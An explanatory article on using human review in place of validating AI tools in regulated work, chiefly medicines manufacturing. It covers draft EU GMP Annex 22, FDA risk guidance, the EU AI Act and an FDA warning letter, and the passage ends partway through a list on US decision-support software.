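# Human review as a control for unvalidated AI tools in regulated decisions

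## Human review in place of validating the tool

In human review, a person checks an AI system's output and takes responsibility for it before anyone uses it. Engineers and regulators often call this "human-in-the-loop". Some regulators let a firm rely on it for non-critical work when the firm cannot test an AI tool to the usual standard. The clearest statement of the terms is in the draft rules on AI in medicines manufacturing that European regulators published in July 2025. Banks, auditors and organisations that make decisions about individuals use the same control.

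### Regulated decisions, validation and controls

A regulated decision is a decision or record that the law requires someone to make or keep in a set way, and that an authority can inspect. A bank's refusal of a loan can be one, as can the record a medicines factory keeps when a manufacturing step goes wrong. The firm must not only get the decision right but also be able to show an inspector, perhaps years later, how it reached the decision and why its method deserved trust.

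Medicines factories work under good manufacturing practice (GMP). EU directives set out its principles, and the European Commission publishes detailed guidelines for interpreting them. One of these guidelines, *Annex 15* (2015), covers validation, which is documented evidence, gathered before use and kept current, that a system does its intended job. For a manufacturing process, the evidence must show that the process can perform "effectively and reproducibly" within set limits. Firms may no longer run a process first and assemble the evidence from its history afterwards. The same principle applies to computer systems. In a draft revision of *Annex 11*, its guideline on these systems, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a body of medicines inspectorates from inside and outside Europe, expects firms to validate a system before use and keep it validated for as long as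 it runs.

The hard part of validation is keeping the evidence current. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, describes the validated state as a claim about continuity, meaning that the system that runs tomorrow is close enough to the one the firm tested for the test results to still apply. Change control supports this claim through a formal procedure in which qualified people review each proposed or actual change and decide whether the old evidence still holds. Without it, the validation report may no longer describe the system in use.

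A control is a step in a process meant to prevent an error or find it before it does harm, such as a second signature or a laboratory test before a batch leaves the factory. Firms combine controls to reach what the Commission calls a "state of control", in which the whole set consistently gives assurance that the process and the product are as they should be. Human review can fall short of this definition because a reviewer may catch errors on Monday morning and miss them on Friday afternoon. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats human oversight as one safety layer within a larger system of risk management, because oversight cannot deal with every risk by itself.

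### An example: searching old deviation reports

A deviation is a recorded departure from an approved manufacturing procedure, such as a drying step that runs longer than the procedure allows. Someone must assess what happened and, if it matters enough, investigate the cause. An investigator will want to check early on whether anything similar has happened before. This means searching an archive of closed reports by many different people, who may have described the same fault in different words. The firm therefore gives the investigator a tool that finds and summarises similar reports.

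Such a tool usually works by retrieval-augmented generation. Software divides the archive into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a new deviation arrives, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to it and passes them to a large language model, which writes the summary. Errors can occur at each stage. The consultant Ulrich Köllisch argues in a trade-press interview (*Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, Pharmaceutical Online) that a firm must govern the whole chain, from the choice of documents to the final text, and keep records linking each answer to its source material.

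Firms already use software on deviation reports. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) describes language-processing tools that group similar deviations, identify root causes and suggest corrective actions. The tool in the example does not identify causes or suggest actions. It gives the investigator material to read, and the investigator decides the cause, though the material can influence that decision. Drapeau points out that showing software can retrieve and summarise closed deviations does not show that it can determine a cause, even with the same model and the same records.

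### Why a generative tool resists validation

Factories routinely validate processes whose results vary, so validation would not be ruled out just because a language model may give different outputs for the same input. Drapeau identifies four more serious difficulties by comparing a language model with the testing requirements in PIC/S's draft AI rules, *Annex 22*. The article is an opinion piece in a trade journal, but the difficulties follow from how firms obtain and run these models.

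A firm that licenses a language model generally cannot inspect the vendor's training text, so it cannot show that its test cases, or documents very like them, were not in it. A good score may therefore reflect recall, when the firm wanted to measure how well the model performs on new material.

Asking the model to explain itself does not help much. For models in critical use, the drafters want a record of the features in the data that contributed to each result. A language model asked for its reasons generates more text, which can be plausible without describing the computation that produced the answer.

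The language model also lacks a usable measure of how likely its output is to be correct. Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each result, and the drafters suggest that a classifier might return "undecided" instead of a guess when the score is very low. A language model's probabilities measure which words are likely to come next, so a false statement in familiar wording can score very high.

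The vendor may also change the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters on its own schedule. If the firm cannot see a change, it cannot put that change through change control.

Some of these difficulties are easier to overcome than others. Drapeau's claim that the independence of test data is unprovable seems too strong. The drafters allow a firm to capture its test data after training has ended, and a factory steadily produces new, unpublished deviation reports that no vendor can have used. (The firm would have to know when training ended, and collect new test data for each new version.) A firm can also limit the vendor's freedom to change the model, either by running a fixed copy on its own servers or by contract. In the draft revision of Annex 11, PIC/S already asks for contracts that cover the release of new versions and the firm's chance to test them first. It is much harder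 to make up for the lack of a faithful explanation and a meaningful confidence score, which a reviewer would have used to decide where to look.

### The bargain

A firm that cannot fully test a tool can use human review instead. PIC/S's draft Annex 22 would exclude generative AI from critical uses but allow it elsewhere, provided that people with adequate qualifications and training are always responsible for ensuring that its outputs suit the intended use. Two further clauses cover any model that informs a human decision "where the effort to test such model has been diminished". They would require the firm to include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any other manual process, and keep records. The operator may need to review every output, depending on how critical the process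 is and how much testing the model has had.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes this as a trade in which a firm tests the model less but makes the human reviewer a documented and monitored part of the process. A firm that only appoints a reviewer has not met its side of that trade. In Bhandari's experience, the human side is harder, because most teams have far more practice in testing software than in showing that somebody reviews consistently.

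The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) also requires that when a computer system replaces manual work, product quality does not fall and the overall risk of the process does not rise. So even when human review replaces validation, an investigator using the deviation tool should do no worse than one searching the archive alone.

Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026, and its terms may change. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reconsidering how far to exclude generative AI. For a workshop that summer, the agency asked experts what level and form of human oversight a firm still needs once it has put technical safeguards around a model (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*, 2026). The answer will matter more if the agency allows generative tools for some critical uses.

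### The case for relying on people

The best argument for accepting human review in place of validation is that regulated industries have long relied on people, who are also variable. The same operator may answer the same question differently on two different days, yet, as Drapeau observes, nobody demands that people become deterministic. Under GMP, firms instead manage this variation by defining responsibilities, writing procedures, qualifying people for particular tasks, monitoring their performance and making a named person responsible for each important decision.

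In Annex 15, for example, the European Commission lists operators among the variable factors that can affect how well equipment cleaning works, and tells firms to base their validation studies on the worst case. Firms that clean by hand must keep confirming, at intervals they can justify, that the cleaning still works. Köllisch similarly notes that firms already validate visual inspection by statistical methods, even though its results vary.

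Drapeau's own template is the aseptic process simulation, a test for factories that make sterile products. The factory runs its process with a nutrient medium in place of the medicine, while operators carry out all the interventions the work normally requires. Contamination counts as a failure whether it came from the room or from someone's technique, so people and process pass or fail together. By the same reasoning, a firm might test a reviewer and a language model as a pair on a defined task, without settling whether the model alone could ever be validated.

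This is a good argument, but the precedent covers only human work whose results somebody measures. In the cleaning and sterility cases, the firm measures residue on a swab or growth in the medium, and neither measurement depends on the judgement of the person under test. The Commission states that a visual check is an important part of the acceptance criteria for cleaning, but that a firm generally may not use it as the only criterion. A reviewer's signature under a generated summary, without evidence of how often that reviewer notices a wrong one, is closer to the visual check alone.

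### Errors that look like correct work

The basic doubt about relying on human review instead of validating the tool is whether reviewers can see enough to catch its errors. An operator on a sterile line can watch the process, but a reviewer of generated text sees only the finished document, with no reliable record of how it was produced. Wrong sentences also sound as confident as correct ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, makes reviewers even more likely to miss errors.

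Some errors are easy to find. If the deviation tool gives the wrong drying time or cites a report that does not exist, an investigator who checks the source will notice. But if the tool misses the one earlier report that mattered, the summary reads just as well, and every statement in it still agrees with its source. The investigator could discover the gap only by searching the archive themselves, which is the work the firm bought the tool to avoid.

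Bhandari's column in Pharmaceutical Online describes a real case of this kind, although the tool classified deviations by risk rather than summarising them. A quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. Nobody noticed that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low until a periodic review compared several months of results. The firm had trained the model on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. The model relied on words such as "sterile" and rated events low, or medium at best, when those words were absent. Some of those deviations should have been rated high risk. The case shows that a competent team can check every output and still miss an error that is visible only when many outputs are compared, and more care over each item might not have helped. It is one consultant's account of one client, so it cannot show how common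 such failures are.

Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. An investigator is in this position if they must sign off on a search as complete but have no time to repeat any part of it.

### Approver, monitor and process owner

"Human-in-the-loop" covers several jobs, and a firm's documents often do not make clear which one the firm means. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a usable test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

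A person is an approver if nothing takes effect without their contribution. Baum and Laux liken this role to a gate and reserve "human-in-the-loop" for it. A mandatory sign-off counts, however routine it has become. A person is a monitor, whom Baum and Laux describe as "on the loop", if the output takes effect unless somebody stops or changes it. A single software setting can determine which role a person has. For example, the investigator is an approver if the deviation tool holds each summary until the investigator accepts it, but a monitor if the tool files the summary automatically and the investigator may delete it later. In the second case, a summary that the investigator is too busy to read stays in the file.

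A process owner oversees the tool's use as a whole rather than each output. This person decides beforehand which archives the tool may search and for what purpose, later reviews the accumulated results, and suspends the tool if a new version makes the old evidence doubtful. Baum and Laux class both setting limits and later review as corrective control. Neither can correct an output that has already taken effect, but both can change how the process runs afterwards. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which changes the tool, the task or the organisation. Legal responsibility does not pass to the vendor at any of these levels. In the draft revision of Annex 11, PIC/S holds the manufacturer fully responsible even when an outside company runs the system, and expects senior managers to oversee the state of control.

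When human review replaces validation of a tool, an approver must answer for each output before it is used. In Bhandari's case, the firm's approvers passed the misclassified deviations, and the people who found the fault were doing a process owner's work. One person may hold both positions, and probably will in a small quality department, but the two jobs require different information. The approver of a summary needs the source reports, and the process owner needs a few months of summaries from every site.

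## Deciding whether a use is non-critical

Before a firm designs a review, it has to decide whether the draft EU rules would allow the tool in that job. Under draft Annex 22, this depends on the kind of model and the kind of use. A firm can usually find out the kind of model by asking its supplier. Classifying the use depends on the phrase "direct impact", which the draft does not define.

### What the scope clause allows

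The PIC/S annex covers only models that learned their function from data, and would allow only static, deterministic ones in critical uses. A static model has fixed parameters and does not keep learning during use. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. A model that meets both conditions may be used where it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, if the firm follows the annex's other requirements for test data, acceptance criteria and monitoring. Models that keep learning, or that may give different outputs for the same input, "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

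The draft presents the exclusion of generative AI from critical uses as a consequence of these limits. This reasoning has a gap, because a firm can freeze a language model, switch off its random sampling and argue that the result is static and deterministic. The present wording still rules out such a model, because it excludes language models by name.

The firm should not use the tool in critical uses. In non-critical uses, it needs a qualified person to answer for the outputs but has wide discretion over everything else, because the annex's other principles "may be considered where applicable". Any department that wants the tool therefore has a strong reason to classify its own use as non-critical.

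A non-critical use is still regulated. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA inspectors' group that drafted the annex with PIC/S, said at an industry conference in April 2026 that normal GMP still applies to AI. His remark comes from Potter's summary in *Innovating Regulation*, which the regulators on the panel did not vet.

### Four uses of the same model

Suppose a quality department wants to use one language model to draft training material, write a product specification, propose the risk class of a new deviation, and summarise closed deviations.

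Training material is the easiest use to classify. Most people would call it non-critical, at least while operators work from the approved procedure and not from the training slides. A wrong slide about gowning could teach an operator a step that contaminates a batch, but the trainer compares the slides with the procedure, operators have to follow the procedure, and the firm assesses them before they work alone.

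A product specification lists the tests a medicine must pass and the limits for each. If the model proposes too wide a limit and nobody notices, the laboratory will pass bad batches even if it follows its documents perfectly. Later checks will not find the error, because they use the specification as their standard. Using a model to propose limits is therefore a critical use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected to a manufacturer's use of AI-generated specifications without adequate review in a warning letter that Drapeau describes. If a tool only copies limits from an approved file into a template, the reviewer can find errors much more easily, but a wrong figure would have the same effect on the product.

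Reasonable people disagree about the other two. A deviation's risk class can decide how thoroughly the firm investigates, so a low rating can end an inquiry before anyone has examined the product closely. PIC/S also gives predicting and classifying data as its examples of critical applications. The argument for calling the use non-critical, however, is that the model only proposes a class and the quality team decides.

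A person's approval is not enough to make the impact indirect. If it were, every reviewed use would be non-critical, and a firm could avoid the exclusion of generative AI by appointing a reviewer. An annex that covers critical uses also sets out duties for operators who make decisions with a model's input, so a use can evidently remain critical when a person makes the decision. The firm should therefore treat the proposed risk class as critical unless something other than the reviewer limits the damage. For example, it might investigate every deviation to the same depth and use the class only to decide which to investigate first.

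Summarising closed deviations is closer to the boundary between non-critical and critical use. The tool does not change existing records, the original reports remain available, and the investigator decides the cause. But if the tool misses an earlier report, a recurring fault can look like an isolated one, and the firm may fail to correct the cause. Whether that impact is "direct" depends on how many steps a direct impact can have between the tool's output and the product.

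Data integrity is a further complication, because generated text becomes part of a GMP record if the investigator pastes the summary into the investigation report. Any mistake in the summary is then an error in the record, whatever the outcome of the investigation. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* paired Annex 22 with a revised chapter on documentation, which brings the accuracy and integrity of documents in every format under risk-based governance. Read broadly, "direct impact on data integrity" could cover almost any text that a firm files. The non-critical label is most defensible if the summary is used only to find reports, the summary stays out of the record, and the investigator has another way to search.

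While "non-critical" remains undefined, a firm could ask what would happen if an output were wrong and the reviewer missed it. The firm has a reasonable case for calling the use non-critical if a later check that does not rely on the output would probably catch the error before it affected a batch or a record, but not if the reviewer is the last check. The question works only for a narrowly described task, and Drapeau considers "deviation management" too broad.

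### ISPE's objections and the case for a bright line

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025), an industry body, objected in its consultation comments of 7 October 2025 that risk is a spectrum and that two classes oversimplify it. It cited ICH Q9(R1), the international guideline on quality risk management, which describes formality in risk management as "not a binary concept". It also pointed to a companion document that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality. ISPE wanted firms to be able to use even language models in critical work if they evaluate them rigorously and justify the risk. For language models, it suggested measures of calibration, relevance, coherence and uncertainty instead of the usual classification scores.

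ISPE's other complaint was that the whole scope depends on "direct impact", a term the drafters never explain. ISPE expected firms to read the term too cautiously, spend money needlessly and delay adoption. It asked for a definition of "critical" in the glossary and for a graduated risk model like the one the FDA has proposed.

The appeal to Q9 is weaker than it looks because the quoted phrase concerns how formal a risk assessment needs to be. A regulator can accept it and still prohibit some of the highest-risk uses. The complaint about the missing definition is much stronger, but ISPE describes only half of the problem. A vague term can make a cautious firm give up a harmless tool, but it can also let an eager firm call a dangerous use non-critical and put patients at risk.

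ISPE also resisted having people check every output, and preferred automated monitoring that sends anomalies to an expert. This could work where wrong outputs look unusual, but it could miss a summary that omits the one important report, because that summary looks normal.

A graded system requires more evidence as the risk rises. For a language model on a vendor's servers, some of the most useful evidence, such as a faithful explanation of each result, may be impossible for a firm to get. The riskiest uses would then be refused anyway after a long argument, which a bright line would avoid.

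A bright-line rule also reduces reliance on the firm's assessment of itself. Kevin O'Donnell, an Irish inspector who led the revision of Q9, spoke on the same panel as Cuddy. According to Potter's summary, he cited a risk assessment that a firm performs to reach a predetermined result as an example of poor behaviour. An inspector can apply a ban on language models without having to examine such an assessment.

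However, the draft sets a clear limit only on the kind of model. The firm still judges whether a use has direct impact, and it has an interest in the answer. A good definition of direct impact would improve the rules whether or not the regulators adopt a graded scale, so it seems the better of ISPE's two requests.

### What has happened to the text since

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes that EMA (2026) published on a February meeting with industry. Trade associations at the meeting asked for the option of generative AI in critical uses under "a robust risk-based framework". The regulators replied that they had no position yet on industry's points. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, understood Cuddy's update at the April conference to mean that stakeholders strongly support modernising the guidance. That does not necessarily mean they support the exclusion.

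Cuddy was more specific in May, in an interview for Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). He said the drafting group would decide whether the text could move away from classifying models as deterministic or probabilistic and instead focus on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and how a firm can mitigate the risks. That change would meet ISPE's main request, but it would also remove the clear part of the present test and leave the decision to depend entirely on the unclear part.

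Much of EMA's expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 concerned guardrails, technical safeguards that block, correct or flag a model's outputs. EMA asked whether human oversight on top of guardrails would be "sufficient to ensure accuracy, traceability, and accountability". It also asked whether there are classes of critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough, and whether building safeguards could take such disproportionate effort that a firm should not use the tool. A "yes" to either of the last two questions would keep a clear limit on use, but the limit would apply to particular decisions rather than to a kind of model.

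The invitation list included academics and regulators, but speakers from industry associations led all six topics, according to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026). Representatives of EFPIA, the European drug companies' federation, led the sessions on human oversight and on the limits of risk mitigation. Industry knows the practical problems best, but it had also asked for the wider scope. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session the next day.

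EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report, and it told industry in February that it expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) instead requires the inspectors to give the European Commission a final text in the fourth quarter of 2026, together with the revised Annex 11 and the chapter on documentation. They could meet that target before firms see the text. In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft on 4 November, and the inspectors had scheduled their last meeting of the year for 25 and 26 November. Neither the workshop report nor a final annex appears to have come out by early December. A firm that classifies its uses now should record its reasons for each classification, because it may have to reclassify them under a different test.

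### The FDA's two-factor test

The graded model that ISPE had in mind comes from the FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The guidance covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including decisions that manufacturers make under GMP. It excludes drug discovery, as well as "operational efficiencies" (such as internal workflows and the drafting of regulatory submissions) that do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

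The firm first states the question that the model will help to answer. It then defines the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence will bear on the same question. Next it rates the model risk from two factors:

- Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer relative to the other evidence.
- Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the answer were wrong, taking into account both the severity of the harm and its probability.

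The firm rates the two factors separately. The consequence depends only on the decision, so it stays the same however the firm uses the model.

In the FDA's manufacturing example, a company that makes an injectable drug in multidose vials wants an AI system to inspect images of every vial and find those with the wrong fill volume. Wrongly deciding that the vials meet the volume specification could leave a clinician unable to withdraw the labelled dose, or lead someone to pool several vials to make one, so the consequence is high. But the company also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release. Because of this independent evidence, the FDA rates the model's influence as low. High consequence and low influence together give a medium model risk.

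In the FDA's clinical example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose that may cause a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high.

The low rating for influence in the vial example may be too low for some faults. A sample will reveal a pump that underfills the whole batch, but it is poor at finding scattered faults. Suppose one vial in a thousand is underfilled and the laboratory measures 50 vials chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains no underfilled vial is 0.999 to the power of 50, or about 95%. For faults of this kind, the AI system supplies nearly all the evidence, so its influence is closer to high. A firm that uses this test should ask which errors its other evidence would detect.

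A human reviewer reduces the model's influence by bringing other evidence to the decision, as when an investigator searches the archive separately. An investigator who only reads the summary and finds it sensible adds little, because the judgement still rests on the model's output.

The table applies both tests to the four uses. The FDA has not rated any of them, and a firm could reasonably rate some of them one step higher or lower.

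| Use | Direct impact? | Decision consequence | Model influence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting training material | Usually no | Low to medium | Low if the trainer works from the approved procedure | Low |
| Summarising closed deviations | Arguable | Medium to high | Low with a separate search, high without one | Medium, or high without a separate search |
| Proposing a risk class | Probably | High | High if the approver sees little beyond the proposal | High |
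| Writing a specification | Yes | High | High if the model proposes the limits | High |

The FDA's test makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Two people who disagree over whether the summary has "direct impact" may find that they agree about the harm from a missed recurrence and disagree only about whether investigators still run their own searches, which they can check. The ratings still depend on expert judgement, as the FDA acknowledges.

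No combination of ratings rules a tool out in advance. Higher model risk means stricter acceptance criteria and more documentation, and the FDA may ask for very little for some low-risk models. A firm could propose a language model for a high-risk decision, but it would need evidence it may not be able to get.

The FDA's January 2025 guidance seems to have remained a draft for much of 2026. EMA (2026) referred to "FDA draft guidance" in its notes on a June meeting about AI in clinical development, and Drapeau still described the guidance as a draft in August. Its recommendations would not bind firms even in final form.

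### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act grades uses by the task that the AI system performs. In its Annex III, the Act lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about public benefits, and it treats AI systems for those uses as high-risk. Article 6(3), as legislators adopted it in 2024, exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify in any of four ways:

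- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles individuals remains high-risk whichever of these tasks it performs. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons. For the uses in Annex III, the duties for high-risk systems, such as human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, apply from 2 December 2027.

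At a bank, software that sorts incoming loan documents by type performs a narrow procedural task, but a tool that scores applicants does not, and it also profiles them. Medicines manufacturing is not on the list, so Article 6(3) does not determine the status of the deviation tool. By analogy, though, summarizing old reports is preparatory work, while proposing a risk class is not, because the risk class is the result of the assessment.

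Like the FDA's test, Article 6(3) takes account of how much the output influences a decision. However, its four conditions depend largely on what the provider intends the system to do. This makes them easier to apply before the system is in use, but people may not use it as intended. For example, an investigator can treat a preparatory summary as the conclusion even if the system and its description haven't changed.

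### How a non-critical use becomes critical

Suppose investigators at first read each summary, open the reports it cites and run their own keyword search. The summaries are good for several months, so they stop running the search. Later, when deadlines are close, they stop opening the reports. Eventually an investigator writes "no similar events" because the summary mentions none. Nobody has changed the software or the written description of its use, but the summary is now the only thing the investigator reads about earlier faults. In the FDA's terms, the model's influence has risen from low to high, while the consequence of a wrong decision hasn't changed.

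A use can also go beyond what was intended when the question changes. A chat tool for finding old reports will usually answer if an investigator asks what probably caused the new fault. Drapeau recommends testing whether reviewers can recognise when a model has exceeded its intended use without warning. The input can change too, as when Bhandari's client applied a classifier to a site outside its training data.

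For critical uses, PIC/S would place the whole process around a model under change control, so that the firm considers a new test when people change how they use the model. For non-critical uses, a firm "may" consider this principle. Adopting it would be sensible but not enough. People rarely file a change request when they stop opening source documents, so the process owner has to look for such changes.

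If the software logs how often investigators open the reports behind a summary, a steady fall is the most direct sign that the summary is replacing those reports. How quickly investigators accept a summary is harder to interpret, because an experienced investigator may read fast. Sampling the questions people type also helps, because requests for a cause or a risk class show that the task has changed.

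If sentences generated by the tool reappear word for word in the conclusions of finished investigations, the tool is probably doing more than finding reports. If an investigation cites an earlier deviation that the tool did not return, someone is still searching by other means. If such citations disappear, either the tool has become very good at finding relevant deviations or nobody is searching by other means anymore. The process owner can find out which by repeating a few searches by hand. If investigators cannot finish their work during an outage, the firm depends on the tool more than the label "non-critical" suggests.

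When these signs appear, the firm can restore the separate search or reclassify the use. Under the current draft, reclassifying a language model's task as critical would mean taking the model off that task. The department that saves time with the tool therefore has a reason to overlook the signs, so the firm should have someone outside the department check for them at fixed intervals.

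## What medicines and medical device regulators require of the review

For a non-critical use such as the deviation tool, draft Annex 22 requires only that a qualified person be responsible for the outputs. The more detailed clauses on human review, which PIC/S wrote for models in critical uses, are optional here. A firm using a language model would be wise to consider them anyway, because they are the only part of the draft that explains what is expected of a reviewer.

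### The reviewer's duties in draft Annex 22

Clause 3.3 requires the description of the intended use to include the reviewer's responsibility, and requires the firm to monitor the reviewer's consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 3.1, an expert in the process is responsible for that description, and the firm approves it before acceptance testing begins. If testing then reveals a weakness, the firm must change the approved description before relying on the reviewer to deal with it.

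For the deviation tool, "the investigator reviews the summary" would be too vague to monitor. A better description would require the investigator to open every report the summary cites, compare each statement with its source, and run a separate keyword search, because a supervisor can check whether someone did those things.

"Consistent performance" is a weak standard on its own, because an investigator who approves every summary without reading it performs consistently. The comparison with other manual processes helps, because a firm that inspects vials by eye wants to know whether its inspectors find the defective ones. But PIC/S does not name a measure for reviewers, so the firm has to choose one.

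Clause 4.3, "No decrease", comes closer to a numerical standard. A model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, which implies that the firm knows how well that process performs. Bhandari concludes in Pharmaceutical Online that a firm needs a measured baseline for the people who do the job today. For example, if investigators search the archive by hand for 50 deviations that each have a known precedent, and find the precedent for 40, the baseline is 80%. The firm should measure it before introducing the tool, because after a few months investigators may no longer search as they used to.

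ISPE objected that AI may change a process so much that a direct comparison becomes impossible. It wanted firms to compare a model with the procedure or tests it replaces, where they can. The objection is fair for the steps of the work, which may have little in common before and after, but less persuasive for the results. An investigator who used to search one site's archive may now search all of them, but the firm can still count how many known precedents each method finds.

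The clause refers to the model's performance, but where a firm relies on review, the model and the reviewer together replace the old process. A firm that tests the model alone could reject a useful tool whose errors reviewers nearly always catch. It could also accept an accurate tool that leads investigators to stop searching for themselves, so that the investigators find less with the tool than they did without it. The firm should therefore apply the "no decrease" test to the model and reviewer together.

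Clause 9.2, which introduces the "undecided" result for very low confidence scores, covers the cases a person has to decide without the model's help. The reviewer then classifies the deviation without seeing a proposed answer. This directs the reviewer's time to the doubtful cases only if the score is low when the model is wrong. A language model has no dependable confidence score, and even a classifier can give a high score to material unlike anything in its training data. Bhandari's client, whose classifier underrated deviations at a packaging site, addressed that risk through change control. It now requires a formal change and an assessment before the classifier is used at a site whose data it wasn't trained on.

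Clause 10.5 covers the records of the reviewed process and may also require "a consistent review and/or test of every output". For the deviation tool, comparing a summary with the reports it cites is a review. Repeating the search is a test, and only this can reveal a report that the tool missed.

ISPE called this clause too prescriptive and warned that it could discourage firms from using machine learning. It proposed wording in which the criticality of the process and the testing of the model "inform the level of review". The objection seems overstated, because PIC/S already makes the level of review depend on those two factors and says only that they "may imply" a check of every output.

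The real disagreement is over automated monitoring, ISPE's alternative. To rely on it, a firm needs evidence that wrong outputs usually fall outside the monitor's thresholds, and a firm that has skipped most of the testing lacks that evidence. ISPE's method therefore suits a well-tested model with a good record. For the deviation tool, the firm should start by checking every summary, and could argue for fewer checks once it has results to support them.

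### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA has already taken action against a firm for failing to review AI output. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter sent on 2 April 2026 to a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. Over three days at the factory in October 2025, investigators found insects and filth in several areas and learned that the firm released finished products without testing them for microorganisms. The labels of two products offered relief from shingles and genital herpes.

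The firm told the investigators it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how the factory must make and check each batch. The FDA found that the firm had failed to review these documents to ensure they were accurate and complied with GMP.

The investigators also found that the firm had distributed its drugs without first validating the manufacturing process. When they pointed this out, the firm said it had not known about the legal requirement because its AI agent's output had never included it. The FDA recorded this answer as an example of overreliance on AI.

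In its letter, the FDA treated the failure to review the documents as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a drug maker's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect the product. For the missing process validation, it cited 21 CFR 211.100, on production and process controls. The firm had stopped making drugs by then. If it resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

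That requirement covers the advice an AI system gives as well as the documents it writes. At the firm, a reviewer could have checked every sentence the agents produced without learning that process validation was missing, unless the reviewer already knew that the law required it. The quality unit therefore has to compare AI-written procedures with the regulations, and needs someone who knows the regulations well enough to notice a gap.

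In *What You're Not Told by AI*, a post on ISPE's blog, David Hubmayr describes the letter as the first GMP warning letter to cite inappropriate use of AI. He argues that the FDA applied its existing standard rather than creating a new one, which seems right because both regulations are much older than generative AI. He also sees the case as an example of automation bias. That may explain why the firm trusted its AI agents, but the case is poor evidence of how reviewers behave, because nobody had reviewed the documents properly.

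For the same reason, the letter does not establish how good a review must be. The FDA did not have to decide how closely a reviewer must read, how much source material to consult, or how many errors a competent reviewer may miss. "Authorised" describes a person's position in the firm, not their skill. Suppose a quality manager signs each AI-written procedure after reading it for two minutes. The firm could say that an authorised person had reviewed and cleared it, but the letter does not show whether the FDA would agree.

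The FDA also did not object to the use of AI to write specifications. Under the current draft of Annex 22, a firm should not use a language model for that job. A company that supplies both markets could therefore be allowed to use a tool in its American factory, with the quality unit's clearance, but not in its European factory.

### When a human check lowers the risk rating

The FDA comes closest to the European bargain in its guidance for medical device factories. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, issued on 3 February 2026, covers software that device makers use in production and quality management, including AI tools. The guidance is non-binding and does not cover software that is itself a medical device. Manufacturers assess whether a failure of each software function could lead to a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety.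 If so, the function has a "high process risk" and needs more rigorous assurance.

Two of the FDA's examples differ in whether a person checks the materials a system delivers. In the first, a stock management system orders materials and has them delivered to the production line, where a qualified person checks them before use. The system might deliver the wrong material, but the person should reject it, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. In the second, a similar system also performs the check, and the manufacturer rates the risk as high because no qualified person checks the material before use.

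The human check justifies the lower rating because the person examines the material itself. Someone who only approved the system's delivery record would have the same wrong information as the system and would probably accept it.

The FDA assumes that the check works and does not ask the manufacturer to show how often the qualified person notices a wrong delivery. That may be reasonable for a labelled drum, but it is much less reasonable for a page of fluent text. In the first example, the manufacturer still has to do some assurance work, including evaluating the software's vendor.

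In another FDA example, which is closer to the deviation tool, a manufacturer uses analytical software to look for trends in data from several databases. It rates the functions that connect the software to those databases as high risk, because if they failed it could miss a quality trend, which in some cases could compromise safety. It gives a lower rating to reporting functions that are not meant to inform quality decisions. By this reasoning, a tool that searches old deviations is high risk if investigators depend on it to recognise recurring faults, however the firm describes its use.

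### Decision-support software that escapes device status

For some clinical software, human review helps determine whether US law treats the product as a medical device at all. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart traces.
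- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health care professional's decisions, or gives the professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

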